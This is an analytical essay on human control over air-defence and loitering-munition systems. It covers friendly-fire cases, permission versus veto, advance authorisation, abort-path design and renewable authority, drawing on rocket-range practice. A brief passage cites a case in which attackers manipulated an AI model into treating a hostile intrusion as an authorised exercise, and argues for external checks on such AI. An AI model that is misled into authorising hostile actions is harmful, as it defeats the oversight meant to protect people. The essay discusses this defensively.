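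The two explanations are also connected, because a wrong identification creates a deadline. A last launch moment exists only if there is a threat to intercept. The aircraft was an airliner on its way to Dubai, so the crew of the Vincennes could have waited until it had flown past. Once they believed it was a fighter, they had a few minutes. Their mistake put them under real time pressure, which a correct label on the track would have removed more effectively than extra time.

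Bode and Watts studied the systems behind the three older cases and concluded that human control over air defence has become "meaningless" in some situations. They mean this in two ways. First, people cannot deliberate properly, partly because the systems work so fast. Second, each function that armed forces hand over to a machine leaves people with slightly less to control, and these losses add up over the years. Bode and Watts describe the remaining operators' roles as "minimal but impossibly complex" and consider the operators unintentionally set up to fail.

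This argument is weakest on speed. Apart from Hajizadeh's ten seconds, crews had between most of a minute and nearly four minutes in the official accounts, and investigators found that there was enough time on the Gettysburg. The captain of the Sides also reached the right judgement about Iran Air 655 while the Vincennes was preparing to fire, which suggests that human control still had some meaning at that moment, although the Sides was not the ship in the gunfight.

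Bode and Watts's account of what operators need holds up better. They list three conditions for meaningful control: understanding how the system works and where it is weak, understanding the situation, and being able to scrutinise the machine's targeting decisions instead of trusting them too much. Nearly four years after they published this list, the Gettysburg's crew fell short on all three conditions: they did not know that IFF was failing, thought the friendly aircraft had landed, and relied too heavily on what the ship's systems showed them. None of the three conditions depends only on how much time operators have.

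A sceptic could object that the Navy was investigating itself and that "sufficient time" is easy to find once the answer is known. Investigators had months to notice a clue that the crew had to pick out among several tracks in the middle of the night, after a real attack. Business Insider notes that fatigue may also have played a part. These conditions make the captain's error easier to understand and are a reason to treat "sufficient" as a judgement rather than a measurement.

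The Navy blamed the crew only in part. Officials told The War Zone that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis combat system since the incident. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group. These admissions support Bode and Watts's view that better training alone will not solve the problem, because even a well-trained operator can be misled by an unreported fault.

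In March 2026, three American F-15E fighters were lost to friendly fire over Kuwait. New Lines Magazine asks whether the aircraft's IFF failed or whether the crew or software on the ground failed to recognise it. Until an official timeline shows what the ground crew saw and how long they had, the incident supports neither explanation and cannot be added to this comparison.

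## Choosing between permission, veto and advance authorisation

Designers still have to check whether permission, veto or advance authorisation fits the time available, because correct information does not help an operator who receives it after the deadline. In the example of the ship defending itself against a low-flying missile, suppose the radar needs 10 seconds to detect and track the missile, the track takes 5 seconds to reach the operator, and a slow decision takes 12 seconds. (Figures in this section are illustrative unless attributed to a named source.) The operator then gives the order 27 seconds after the missile crosses the radar horizon.

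The last moment to launch against the slower missile is at 83 seconds, so the order comes 56 seconds early. For the faster missile, the last moment is at 26 seconds, so the order comes one second late. The launcher's response time would delay the launch further.

### What to change before removing the person

Several changes could recover that second while a person still approves each launch.

| Change, against the faster missile | Time needed | Time available | Margin |
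|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 s | 26 s | −1 s |
| Second ship 20 km forward | 27 s | 48 s | +21 s |
| Operator at the radar's own display | 23 s | 26 s | +3 s |
| Part of the decision made beforehand | 19 s | 26 s | +7 s |

The forward ship helps most, provided its data arrives within the 5 seconds allowed for relaying the track. Moving the operator to the radar's own display shortens the relay, perhaps to one second.

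The captain can also settle part of the question before any missile appears. No airliner flies 5 metres above the sea at 900 metres per second, so the captain can order the crew to treat such an object as hostile unless it identifies itself as friendly. The operator then has to check only the speed, the height and the identification reply, which might take 4 seconds instead of 12. This works only if the conditions are narrow. The Patriot computer that misclassified a Tornado as an anti-radiation missile was also applying criteria set in advance by people, and those criteria were too broad.

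These margins are for a single missile. If two fast missiles appear together and one operator handles them one at a time, the second order comes at 39 seconds, 13 seconds too late. With a second operator, it would come at 27 seconds. Against slow missiles, one operator could handle five in a row and give the last order at 75 seconds.

A ship that wants time for a second shot at the faster missile has only about 12 seconds before it must launch the first. Getting permission takes 15 seconds even with the shorter relay and the simpler decision, so a ship on its own cannot require permission for the first shot and still have time for a second. With the forward ship, it would have about 34 seconds, which is enough.

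### When time runs out

The 12-second decision is a slow case. If a typical decision takes 6 seconds, the order comes at 21 seconds and permission usually works even against the faster missile. The designers still have to specify what the system does when the operator has not answered by the last launch moment. It can hold fire or it can fire, and firing by default is justified only if:

***p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W***

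Here *p* is the chance that the target is hostile, *M* is the loss from not firing at a hostile target, and *W* is the loss from a wrongful attack. The condition is equivalent to *p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*).

Suppose a missile kills 20 people on average if the ship does not launch an interceptor, and a wrongful launch at an airliner kills 135. Firing by default then requires a more than 87% chance that the target is hostile. If the only harmless objects in the area are uncrewed drones, and hitting one counts as a loss equal to one life, the threshold drops to about 5%.

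*M* is the extra loss from not firing, so it depends on the ship's other defences. If a close-in gun would stop half of the missiles that the interceptors would otherwise have engaged, *M* falls from 20 to 10 and the threshold for an airliner rises to 93%. The default can also differ between weapons on the same ship. Decoys released by mistake do little harm, so the system might release decoys when time runs out but not fire missiles.

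Counting deaths is the simplest way to fill in the formula, but a government may give more weight to civilians, and the law may forbid an attack even when the calculation supports it. Someone has to choose the values beforehand. Michael Santoro, a professor of management writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, argues that the balance between missed threats and unintended harm should come from doctrine, rules of engagement and political accountability. He doubts that individual operators could strike that balance consistently under time pressure.

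### What a veto is worth

Suppose a system marks 1,000 tracks for attack and 20 of them are not hostile. If operators with a veto catch 30% of these mistakes in time, they prevent 6 wrongful attacks and the system carries out the other 14.

The 30% could arise if operators decide in time on half of the 20 tracks and recognise the mistake in 60% of those. If the same operators, working at the same speed, had to approve each attack instead of vetoing it, the system would never attack the ten tracks on which they ran out of time. They would wrongly approve four of the other ten. However, they would also be late on some real threats. If that happened with 5% of the 980 hostile tracks, 49 threats would go unanswered.

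| | Veto | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful attacks, out of 20 possible | 14 | 4 |
| Real threats not fired on, out of 980 | 0 | 49 |

The table assumes that operators never reject a real threat. With the losses used above, permission prevents ten wrongful attacks and saves 1,350 lives, while 980 lives are lost to the 49 unanswered threats. Permission is therefore better here. If operators were late on 10% of the real threats, 1,960 lives would be lost and the veto would be better.

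The rule for the default gives the same answers, as long as *p* is calculated only from tracks on which time ran out. Of those 59 tracks, 49 are hostile, or 83%, which is below the 87% threshold, so the system should hold fire. Across all 1,000 tracks, 98% are hostile, which would favour firing. Operators run out of time mostly on ambiguous tracks, so a designer who uses the average for all tracks will make firing the default too often.

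Bode and Watts adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey to distinguish systems that need a person's approval for each target the program selects from systems that give the person only a "time-restricted veto". They argue that this difference can disappear in practice, because approval becomes a time-restricted veto when an air defence system runs at machine speed.

This follows if the crew gets into the habit of approving requests, but not from speed alone, because a missile that needs permission stays on its launcher if nobody answers. If an operator approves every request immediately, all 20 wrongful attacks go ahead, as they would under a veto that nobody uses.

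### How existing systems divide the decision

Many air defence systems can switch between these arrangements, so a system's name does not show how much a person decides. One example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. It can operate in automatic or manual mode against air targets, according to the US Navy training text *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*. If the gun can reach 1.5 km, a missile at 300 metres per second crosses that distance in 5 seconds. A decision that takes 12 seconds therefore has to start well before the missile is in range, or the crew has to authorise automatic fire in advance.

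Official statements do not always make clear whether a system relies on permission, veto or advance authorisation. Bode and Watts quote a British minister who told Parliament in 2014 that a human must authorise weapons release even with the Phalanx. They also cite British doctrine, which says the gun can destroy incoming rockets in self-defence within "very limited parameters". The two statements are compatible if "authorise" means switching on the automatic mode, but a listener could easily have thought that a person approves each burst.

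The Aegis combat system, which the Vincennes and the Gettysburg both carried, covers the whole sequence "from detection to kill", according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Its crew sets the degree of automation through doctrine statements. *Fire Control Systems*, another Navy training text, explains that these define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. A doctrine statement that includes firing is an advance authorisation in software. For example, it might cover any object that approaches from one sector below a certain height and above a certain speed.

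Aegis also has a fire-inhibit switch, which Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None*. The crew can use it to block launches even when the software would fire automatically. It cannot stop a missile that has already launched, so a crew that relies on it as a veto has to use it before launch and needs to know how long the switch takes to work.

A largely automatic system can still require a physical step of this kind. The Federation of American Scientists' *Weapon Posture 1*, an old Navy training slide, describes a state in which the ship's computers may track and engage automatically at the commander's discretion. The crew must still take some further action before any weapon can fire.

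Patriot shows how such a step can fail. John Hawley, a psychologist who began working on the system in the late 1970s, writes in a 2017 report for the think tank CNAS that it has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), in which Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes its five-second minimum, draws on his account of the F/A-18 that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. After the loss of the Tornado, the Army had ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby so that they could not fire without a deliberate human step. The tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready" only as a preparation, but the order caused the missiles to fire. Hawley thinks the director either did not know this would happen or forgot in the heat of the moment.

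The Army's safeguard required a person to act before the automatic mode could attack, but the control did not show what that person would be authorising. If a switch marked "ready" makes the system attack whatever the computer has already selected, its user may give advance authorisation without realising it.

Active protection systems on armoured vehicles, which shoot down incoming rockets and missiles, leave the least time for human intervention. A rocket fired from 100 metres away at 200 metres per second arrives in half a second. A person needs about a third of a second just to choose between two buttons and press one, so neither permission nor a veto is realistic. The crew instead decides beforehand whether to switch the system on, and has to consider who might be standing near the vehicle when it fires.

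### The argument over deciding in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) asks whether a commander can be responsible for attacks that happen too fast for anyone to follow, and proposes a document called an advance control directive. She models it on the medical advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

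A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and others. They would simulate fast operations in slow motion so that people could examine each decision. The directive would list the missions it permits, the expected terrain and weather, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for each function, and what records the system must keep. Devitt adds that the commander has to understand the system and receive all the relevant facts, because a signature based on selective information would not make the commander responsible.

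She acknowledges a wealth of evidence that medical directives, her model, often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and nobody can discuss every possibility beforehand. She replies that designers can limit a machine to a few functions for which planning is feasible, and that a machine, unlike a patient, can't change its mind. But relatives and doctors interpret a medical directive when something unexpected happens, whereas a weapon that has lost contact with its commander can only apply its instructions.

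Eric Wesley, a retired US Army lieutenant general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, defend a similar position in Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026). They imagine a commander who authorises a system to attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour inside a fixed area, with confidence thresholds and an abort procedure. They doubt that a tired operator who clicks "approve" in the final second would add much. They would still keep the power to terminate an operation and require the most direct human review where a system selects people as targets or operates in populated areas.

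Their comparison of human and machine accuracy is weaker than it looks. They compare experimental algorithms, which reached about 98.8% on recognition tasks, with a retired general's recollection that the Army could accept a tank gunner who identified 80% of vehicles on flash cards. The 80% is a pass mark, not the average score of trained gunners, and the two tests may not have been equally hard. Recognising a tank also does not show whether its crew is trying to surrender.

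Santoro goes further and calls late override the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's mistakes in combat. His example is a white van that may be carrying explosives. He argues that if an experienced soldier would judge the van by systematic cues, engineers can build those cues into a model, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. He answers the objection that combat is too varied for any model by arguing that a situation too new for a well-trained model will probably defeat a hurried operator too. He would have operators watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a drift in its pattern of attacks, instead of second-guessing individual targets.

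Critics of advance approval point to events that cannot be foreseen when it is given. Devitt herself cites the International Committee of the Red Cross, which insists on effective supervision and timely deactivation because the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to anticipate. ARI's paper is relevant to Santoro's reply about new situations, because it describes how a machine-learning system outside the conditions it was trained on can give wrong answers with full confidence, without the system or its operator detecting the problem. Its example is Maven, whose image recognition was trained mainly on data from Afghanistan and was little use for following refugees in Ukraine until the developers added local satellite images. A person in an unfamiliar situation may at least realise that it is unfamiliar and hold fire, though ARI also predicts that operators under time pressure will approve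 what the machine proposes.

How much the scene can change depends largely on how long the authorisation lasts. Suppose civilian vehicles enter an area at random, once every four hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives is 22% during a one-hour authorisation, 4% during ten minutes and 0.2% during the 26 seconds of a ship's engagement. The critics therefore have a strong case against Wesley and Poynton's one-hour mission if a road runs through the area, and a much weaker one against a ship's authorisation to fire at fast, low objects over open sea. A commander who wants to keep the one-hour mission could divide it into shorter periods and have someone check the area before each renewal.

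Advance limits can also be combined with late intervention. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, concludes that human control of autonomous weapons is most effective when people exercise it over the entire targeting process. Wesley and Poynton's plan includes a way to abort, and Santoro's includes monitoring. Both still need an operator who can notice a fault and stop the system in time, so deciding limits early reduces reliance on the override but does not make it unnecessary.

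### When a person adds anything

Santoro's case against late override assumes an operator who has no more information than the machine. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to calculate how much difference an operator makes. Their measure, for a system that classifies targets and a person who decides whether to attack, is:

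**human share = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) ÷ *H*(*Z*)**

*Y* is the machine's classification and *Z* is the outcome, attack or no attack. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The formula gives the fraction of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's classification is known. If the operator always follows the machine, no uncertainty remains and the human share is zero.

For example, suppose the machine recommends attacking half of all tracks, and the operator is as likely to overrule a recommendation to attack as one not to attack. The operator's share is 72% if they follow the machine 80% of the time, 29% if they follow it 95% of the time, and 8% if they follow it 99% of the time.

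Douer and Meyer then calculate the share for an ideal operator who knows how good the machine is and makes the best use of both sources of information. They measure the operator's and the machine's abilities by sensitivity, which is the distance between average readings for targets and non-targets, in standard deviations. They assume that the operator and the machine observe different, uncorrelated properties of the target.

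| Machine's sensitivity compared with the operator's | Human share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Almost 100% |
| Equal, both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, both high | 40–60% |
| More than double | Below 20% |
| More than triple | Close to 0% |

These figures hold when the operator and the machine's designers agree on how serious each kind of error is. When they disagree strongly, the operator's share can reach 40–50% even if the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, because the operator no longer trusts its recommendations.

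A high share is not necessarily good. An operator who tossed a coin for every track would score 100%, because the machine's advice would not affect the outcome. The model's ideal operator would not do this, but a real one might, so a reviewer who calculates the share from a system's records also has to check whether the operator's changes were correct.

A low share can also mislead, because it averages over all cases. An operator who overrules the machine on one track in a hundred has a low share, but that one decision may prevent an attack on an airliner.

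The model also leaves out time. Douer and Meyer find that permission and a veto can give the same human share, because the same information reaches the same person. That is true only if the person always answers before the deadline. In the example of 1,000 tracks, the same operators allowed 14 wrongful attacks with a veto and 4 with permission, and the whole difference came from cases in which they missed the deadline.

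Even so, the model shows why an operator who sees only the same track as the machine can add little once the machine is much better at reading it. To be useful, the operator then needs another source of information, such as a camera, a flight schedule or a radio call to the pilot, which can reveal something the machine has missed. The check also has to fit the time available. A 15-second radio call fits easily into the 56 seconds left over against the slower missile, but there is no time for it against the faster one.

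## Designing the override path

An operator who has noticed a mistake still needs a working way to stop the attack. The override path is the whole chain of people, controls, links and weapon functions that a stop order has to pass through, and a fault anywhere along it can leave the weapon running. The chain is longer than it looks. In 2008 the launch rules of the FAA, the US civil aviation regulator, listed what belongs to the system that commands a rocket's destruction. The list covered every activation switch, the software and linkages behind it, the transmitters and antennas, and even the power supply and air conditioning. (Figures in this section are illustrative unless attributed to a named source.)

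### Following one stop order

Suppose a loitering munition is diving at a parked vehicle at 50 metres per second when a child steps out from behind it.

| Step | Time | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|
| The picture reaches the operator | 0.6 s | 30 m |
| The operator recognises the child and presses the abort control | 5 s | 250 m |
| The order reaches the munition | 0.6 s | 30 m |
| The munition checks the order and starts to turn away | 2 s | 100 m |
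| Total | 8.2 s | 410 m |

As calculated earlier, the munition must travel about another 60 metres to miss by 20 metres, so the override can work only if the child appears while the munition is still at least 470 metres away. Halving the munition's response time would cut that distance by 50 metres, compared with 30 metres for halving both link delays, and might cost less than a faster link.

The abort control should be a physical switch within the operator's reach that looks and feels different from the firing switch. Vandenberg Space Force Base's *30th safety personnel prove integral to automated system's integration* describes how, in a conventional rocket launch, a safety officer sends an "arm" command and then a "destruct" command. Requiring two commands protects against an accidental press but takes longer. A single press is enough for an order the operator can reverse, such as breaking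 off and circling, but destroying the weapon may justify a second.

The override order is a very short message, so it should not have to wait behind video on the link. The console can also send it more than once. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of being lost, the chance that three copies are all lost is one in a thousand.

The munition must then verify that the order came from its own side. Its computer can check the message's cryptographic code in a small fraction of a second, whereas an operator would need several seconds to type a password. Operators should therefore prove their identity to the console before the mission.

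The last step is to confirm that the attack has stopped. A light that comes on when the operator presses the switch shows only that the console works. FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), a guidance document for rocket operators, treats an abort as accomplished when, for example, the engine's net thrust has fallen to zero. For the munition, the equivalent would be a visible change of course and a report that the warhead is disarmed. That evidence reaches the operator at least 3.2 seconds after the press. An acknowledgement that the order has arrived takes only 1.2 seconds, so an operator who doesn't get one can try again 2 seconds sooner. The munition flies 100 metres in that time.

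Test ranges already separate some of these signals. US ranges use the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) for the systems that destroy stray rockets and missiles. It includes one telemetry output for a receiver's check channel and another for a valid command, which should let the ground crew tell whether the link is working and, separately, whether the receiver has accepted a command.

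### Who may stop an attack

The 8.2 seconds include no command delay, because the operator is allowed to abort without asking anyone. If the operator needed a superior's agreement and getting it took 12 seconds, the total would be 20.2 seconds, and the munition would fly more than a kilometre before it started to turn.

Another reason to require fewer approvals for an abort is that an unnecessary abort usually does less harm than a wrongful attack. An unnecessary abort may waste fuel and give the target time to move, while failing to abort when necessary may kill a child. If an unnecessary abort is one-twentieth as bad as a wrongful attack, aborting is better whenever the chance that the attack is wrong exceeds about 5%.

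The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) defines a "control entity" as a person or software authorised to command an unmanned system. A control entity can authorise another and can withdraw or transfer that authorisation "at any time". This gives people already in the chain of authorisation the power to stop an attack. But the person who spots the error may be someone else, as on the Gettysburg, where a lawyer spotted it but nobody with authority gave an order in response. A designer can provide for this by giving several people a stop control and requiring the normal firing approval before an attack resumes.

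Giving many people the authority to stop an engagement suits a munition that can circle and try again. It suits a ship's interceptor less well, because if someone calls off the interceptor when the missile is real, there may be no time to launch another interceptor. Designers might limit the ship's stop control to people who can see the air picture, while still letting each of them use it without asking permission.

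### Keeping the path separate from the targeting software

If the computer that selects targets also processes the abort command, a single fault can make it choose the wrong target and prevent the abort. Suppose the targeting software fails on one flight in 1,000 and the override path on one in 100. If the failures are independent, both occur on one flight in 100,000. If a tenth of the targeting faults also disable the override, both occur on about one flight in 9,000, eleven times as often.

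The destruct system on the Space Shuttle's boosters had its own radio receivers, power sources and explosive charges, according to NASA. A small drone cannot carry a duplicate of everything, but a separate processor that can disarm the warhead weighs little. Designers have to look for what that processor still shares with the drone's main system, such as a battery, an antenna or a navigation receiver. The Range Commanders Council's standard includes an analysis of single-point failures for this reason.

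Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, extends the argument to artificial intelligence in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. He contends that safeguards inside an AI system share its weaknesses, since an enemy who can manipulate its inputs can also affect what it treats as permitted. His example is a cyberattack in which attackers got an AI model to treat a hostile intrusion as an authorised defensive exercise. He proposes that a mechanism outside the AI check permission at the point of action, preferably anchored in hardware the AI does not control. Oktenli offers no trial results, and an external check can still fail if it relies on the AI's description of the target. A check that compares the weapon's position and the time with preset limits avoids that problem because it does not depend on identifying the target.

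The operator also needs evidence separate from the system's classification. Showing unprocessed video beside a symbol marked "hostile tank" gives the operator a chance to notice that the vehicle is a bus.

### Showing the time left

An operator watching the dive cannot easily judge whether an abort would still work. In the example, the operator has to press abort at least 3.8 seconds before impact, because the order takes 0.6 seconds to arrive, the response takes 2 seconds and the turn takes about 1.2 seconds. At that point the munition is about 190 metres from the target, but the screen shows it 220 metres away because the picture is 0.6 seconds old.

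The console should do this arithmetic and show how long a press will remain effective. A countdown to impact would overstate that time by nearly four seconds. The display should also show when the time has run out, because the operator may still be able to warn someone on the ground.

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires interfaces to give "transparent feedback on system status" and to indicate clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. A countdown fits both requirements, although the directive does not mention one. But people under visible time pressure may act before they have understood the scene. Hurrying does less damage if the only action available is to break off the engagement and look again.

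### Abort commands and renewable authority

An abort command works only if it reaches the munition, so if the link has failed, the attack continues. Under renewable authority, the munition may attack only while it keeps receiving fresh signals, so a broken link stops the attack without anyone having to act.

The difficulty is that ordinary radio losses can also stop a legitimate attack. Suppose the console sends one renewal a second for ten minutes, each renewal has an independent 10% chance of failing to arrive, and the munition's authority lapses after three misses in a row. A run of three misses starts at a particular renewal if the previous one arrived and the next three do not, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1³, or 0.0009. With 600 renewals, the expected number of such runs is 0.54. The chance of at least one is approximately:

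**chance of a wrongful lapse ≈ 1 − e^(−*N* × (1 − *q*) × *q*^*k*)**

Here *N* is the number of renewals, *q* is the chance of losing each one, and *k* is the number of consecutive misses that ends the authority. For *k* = 3, the result is about 42%. Allowing more misses reduces it sharply, but the munition then flies further without supervision.

| Misses before authority lapses | Flights with a wrongful lapse | Link failures too close to the target for a lapse to help |
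|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | Within about 310 m |
| 4 | 5% | Within about 360 m |
| 5 | 0.5% | Within about 410 m |
| 6 | 0.05% | Within about 460 m |

The distances allow for the wait until authority lapses, the 2-second response and the turn. If the link fails when the weapon is closer to the target than this, the attack goes ahead, so renewable authority does not protect anyone in the final seconds.

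A wrongful lapse is also less serious if the munition can recover from it. A drone that pulls up, circles and waits for the renewals to resume loses perhaps a minute. If drones destroyed themselves instead, a 42% lapse rate would make them almost useless.

Renewable authority should supplement the abort command, because withholding renewal stops a weapon more slowly than sending an abort. If the operator has just sent a renewal, it takes 0.6 seconds to arrive and then extends the authority for another 3 seconds. An explicit abort would take effect 3 seconds earlier, in which time a weapon moving at 50 metres per second travels 150 metres.

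If the console sends renewals automatically, they will continue even if the operator falls asleep, so they confirm only that the radio works. Renewals could instead depend on the operator holding down a switch during the final approach, when a lapse in attention is most dangerous. Releasing the switch would send an immediate abort. The console should also stop renewing when the video freezes, because the link may still carry renewals after the operator has lost the picture. In the underwater trials described earlier, commands continued to get through after the picture had broken down.

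Directive 3000.09 implicitly supports renewable authority. It defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one that operators can stop before it does unacceptable damage, "including in the event of a weapon system failure". Its definition of failure includes jamming and degraded communications. A radio abort alone cannot meet that standard because it will not work when communications fail. The weapon also needs an onboard function that stops the attack without an order.

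### Why jamming changes the numbers

The figures in the table depend on losses being independent of each other, but jamming, hills and buildings block many renewals in succession. Suppose a munition receives every renewal for nine minutes and none for one minute. The average loss is still 10%, but authority lapses on every such flight, whether the limit is three misses or six. To keep its authority through the outage, the munition would need a limit of more than 60 misses, which would let it fly more than 3 km unsupervised.

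Repeating an abort command runs into the same difficulty. Three copies sent within a second all fail if the link is down for a minute, so the one-in-a-thousand figure no longer applies. Sending copies by two routes, such as satellite and direct radio, helps only if the same cause is unlikely to block both.

Designers therefore need to know how long outages last, which an average loss rate does not show. If most outages last under two seconds and a few last minutes, a limit of four or five misses will cover the short ones, but no acceptable limit is high enough for the long ones. For those, designers have to choose what the weapon does next.

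### What the weapon does without a link

When authority lapses, the weapon is still in the air with fuel and explosives on board. A 2018 US Army safety briefing by Fornoff lists loss of communications, an unsafe return to base, and difficulty knowing when a system is in an unsafe state among the hazards of armed unmanned systems. A badly chosen response to lost communications can create the other two hazards.

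| Outcome | What it needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Fuel, navigation without the operator and a clear route | An armed weapon approaches its own side |
| Loiter | Fuel and a safe area to circle in | The fuel runs out before the link recovers |
| Divert | A harmless place, chosen beforehand and within reach | People may have moved there |
| Disarm | A warhead that the weapon can make safe in flight | The weapon still falls, and may leave explosives on the ground |
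| Self-destruct | A reliable destruct function and nobody underneath | Fragments |

Disarming a weapon does not by itself make it harmless. A 15 kg drone that hits the ground at 50 metres per second has as much kinetic energy as a one-tonne car moving at about 22 km per hour. The drone also needs to be steered away from people.

An override usually works better if it triggers a sequence of actions rather than a single one. A munition might break off its attack, circle inside the approved area for two minutes, then divert to an empty field and disarm, destroying itself only if it could not reach the field. The order depends on the setting, since self-destruction may be the simplest choice over the sea but the worst over a town.

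Similarly, the FAA holds that aborting a rocket flight should never put the public at greater risk than letting it continue. If tracking data is lost while a rocket is endangering a populated area, FAA guidance is to delay destroying it until a rocket flying normally would have passed the area. A weapon that has lost its communication link needs the same kind of rule, and it needs an onboard map to follow it.

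The last option is to continue the attack. Under an earlier edition of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that lost communications was not allowed to select and engage targets that no authorised operator had chosen. The directive did not forbid finishing an attack on a target that an operator had already selected, even if civilians had since arrived. The 2023 edition dropped this clause but kept the time and area limits described earlier. A weapon that cannot meet those limits must break off if it has no link for requesting operator input. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a further update as pending in 2026, so designers should check which text applies.

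### How rocket ranges stop a stray vehicle

Launch ranges have decades of experience with override paths, because a rocket that leaves its course may reach a town within seconds. A flight termination system ends the flight by shutting down the engines or breaking the vehicle up. On the Shuttle's boosters, explosive charges would have cut open the motor casings along 70% of their length. (Whether nuclear missiles should carry such systems in service is a separate debate.)

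In a conventional launch, a Mission Flight Control Officer watches tracking data and compares the rocket's path with its planned trajectory and with protected zones. The officer needs time to react, so the FAA advises operators to diagram every step from the violation of a limit to the completed abort, and to determine each delay to within 0.1 seconds. Operators then move the limit earlier by the total delay. In the FAA's example, the last safe point comes 230 seconds after lift-off and the abort takes 2 seconds, so the limit is 228 seconds.

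The officer's decision time is usually the largest of these delays and among the least certain. According to the FAA, it depends on training and on how many sources the officer has to check, and it is typically longer when the rocket seemed to be working normally before the failure. Operators are supposed to estimate it by timing officers' responses to simulated failures, starting when the display shows the violation. Some officers learn to act before the rocket crosses the limit, which can make their effective delay negative. A weapon operator could also act early if the abort were easy to reverse.

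Launch operators may also have rules for a rocket that is "obviously erratic". The FAA does not let them rely on such a rule in a safety analysis, because nobody can say exactly when a rocket meets that description. The same objection applies to a weapon whose safety case relies on the operator noticing that something looks wrong.

Rocket launch ranges use a similar form of renewable authority. If all tracking data disappears, a countdown starts, and the flight ends when the countdown reaches zero. Its length depends on the rocket's state when the data stopped, such as how soon the rocket could reach a protected area. Without tracking data, a healthy rocket with a broken transmitter looks the same as a tumbling one, so the FAA wants the countdown to be long enough to cover expected gaps. This allowance doesn't apply to a rocket already outside the limits of a useful mission. For a loitering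 munition, this suggests allowing a longer loss of contact while it circles over open country and only a short one once it dives.

Launch ranges are now removing the officer from the override path. An autonomous flight safety system carries the rules on the rocket and can end the flight without a signal from the ground. Such a system flew in a backup "shadow" mode on several launches before first serving as the main destruct system on a Falcon 9 in February 2017, according to Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos*. The FAA gives the typical uncertainty in an autonomous system's total delay as 0.1 seconds (one standard deviation), and a much larger figure when a person is involved.

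Cost also drove the change. A commander quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo* estimates that a conventional launch needs about 16 range systems and an autonomous one about five. The US ranges will still support human-commanded destruction for existing test programmes until 1 October 2030, Defense Daily reports, but after that any programme that needs it must supply its own.

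The change removed the human veto. Vandenberg Space Force Base's *New automated system ensures launch safety* quotes the base's chief of safety as saying that ground transmitters cannot terminate an autonomous launch. This is reasonable for a rocket because software can measure the dangerous errors, such as a wrong position, speed or heading. But a munition can fly towards the wrong house without making any of these errors. Automatic termination can enforce a weapon's limits of time and area faster than any operator, but a person still has to recognise that the house is the wrong one, and needs an abort command to stop the munition.

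### Could an enemy use the stop channel?

A common objection to override paths is that an enemy could attack any channel that can stop a weapon. The enemy might send a false stop order or block the signals that maintain the weapon's authorization to engage.

Authentication protects against false orders. The channel should also carry only orders to stop, so that an intruder who got past the authentication could waste a weapon but not redirect it. Rocket ranges face the same risk in a milder form. The FAA's 2008 rules required command transmitters to have spare signal power and to switch over without giving an unauthorised transmitter a chance to take control of the destruct receiver.

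Blocking is harder to counter, because renewable authority is meant to stop the attack when the signals stop. If jamming ends 20% of attacks, a force has to launch 25% more munitions to complete the same number. Whether that loss is justified depends on how many wrongful attacks the arrangement prevents. It may be acceptable near a town, but a ship that loses a fifth of its interceptors during a missile attack could sink.

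Weapons that face constant jamming can use other safeguards. A fibre-optic link keeps the operator in control where the range allows one. Otherwise, the weapon can carry a timer and a boundary that end the attack without an outside signal. A commander could also suspend the renewal requirement for a fixed period and area, which turns the arrangement into advance authorisation. There is a precedent for this in the Range Commanders Council's standard, which covers receivers with a fail-safe function that can be switched on or off by command from the ground. The commander should decide on any suspension before launch, and the operator's display should show that losing the link will no longer stop the attack.

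## Writing time limits as requirements and testing them

An override path can have a dedicated abort switch, a fast link and a separate processor and still be too slow. A buyer will find this out before the weapon enters service only if the contract sets a time limit and someone tests the whole path against it. Civil engineers have written such limits for decades. The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a passenger jet, show the danger of basing a limit on an optimistic guess about how quickly people will react.

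### How far a guard must stand from a machine

Many factory presses have a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the press when someone reaches through it. The press needs a moment to stop, so the curtain has to stand far enough away that a hand cannot reach the moving parts first. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the international standard for placing such guards, requires designers to work out that distance. A guide from a manufacturer of safety equipment, Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, gives the current formula:

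**S = (K × T) + DDS + Z**

*S* is the distance and *K* is the speed at which a person approaches, which is 2,000 mm per second for a hand or arm and 1,600 mm per second for someone walking. *T* is the time from the moment the curtain senses the hand until the danger has ended. *DDS* is how far a hand can get past the curtain before the beams detect it, and *Z* is an allowance for factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes. The 2010 edition used a single allowance, *C*, instead of *DDS* and *Z*, so many engineers still know the formula as *S* = *K* × *T* + *C*.

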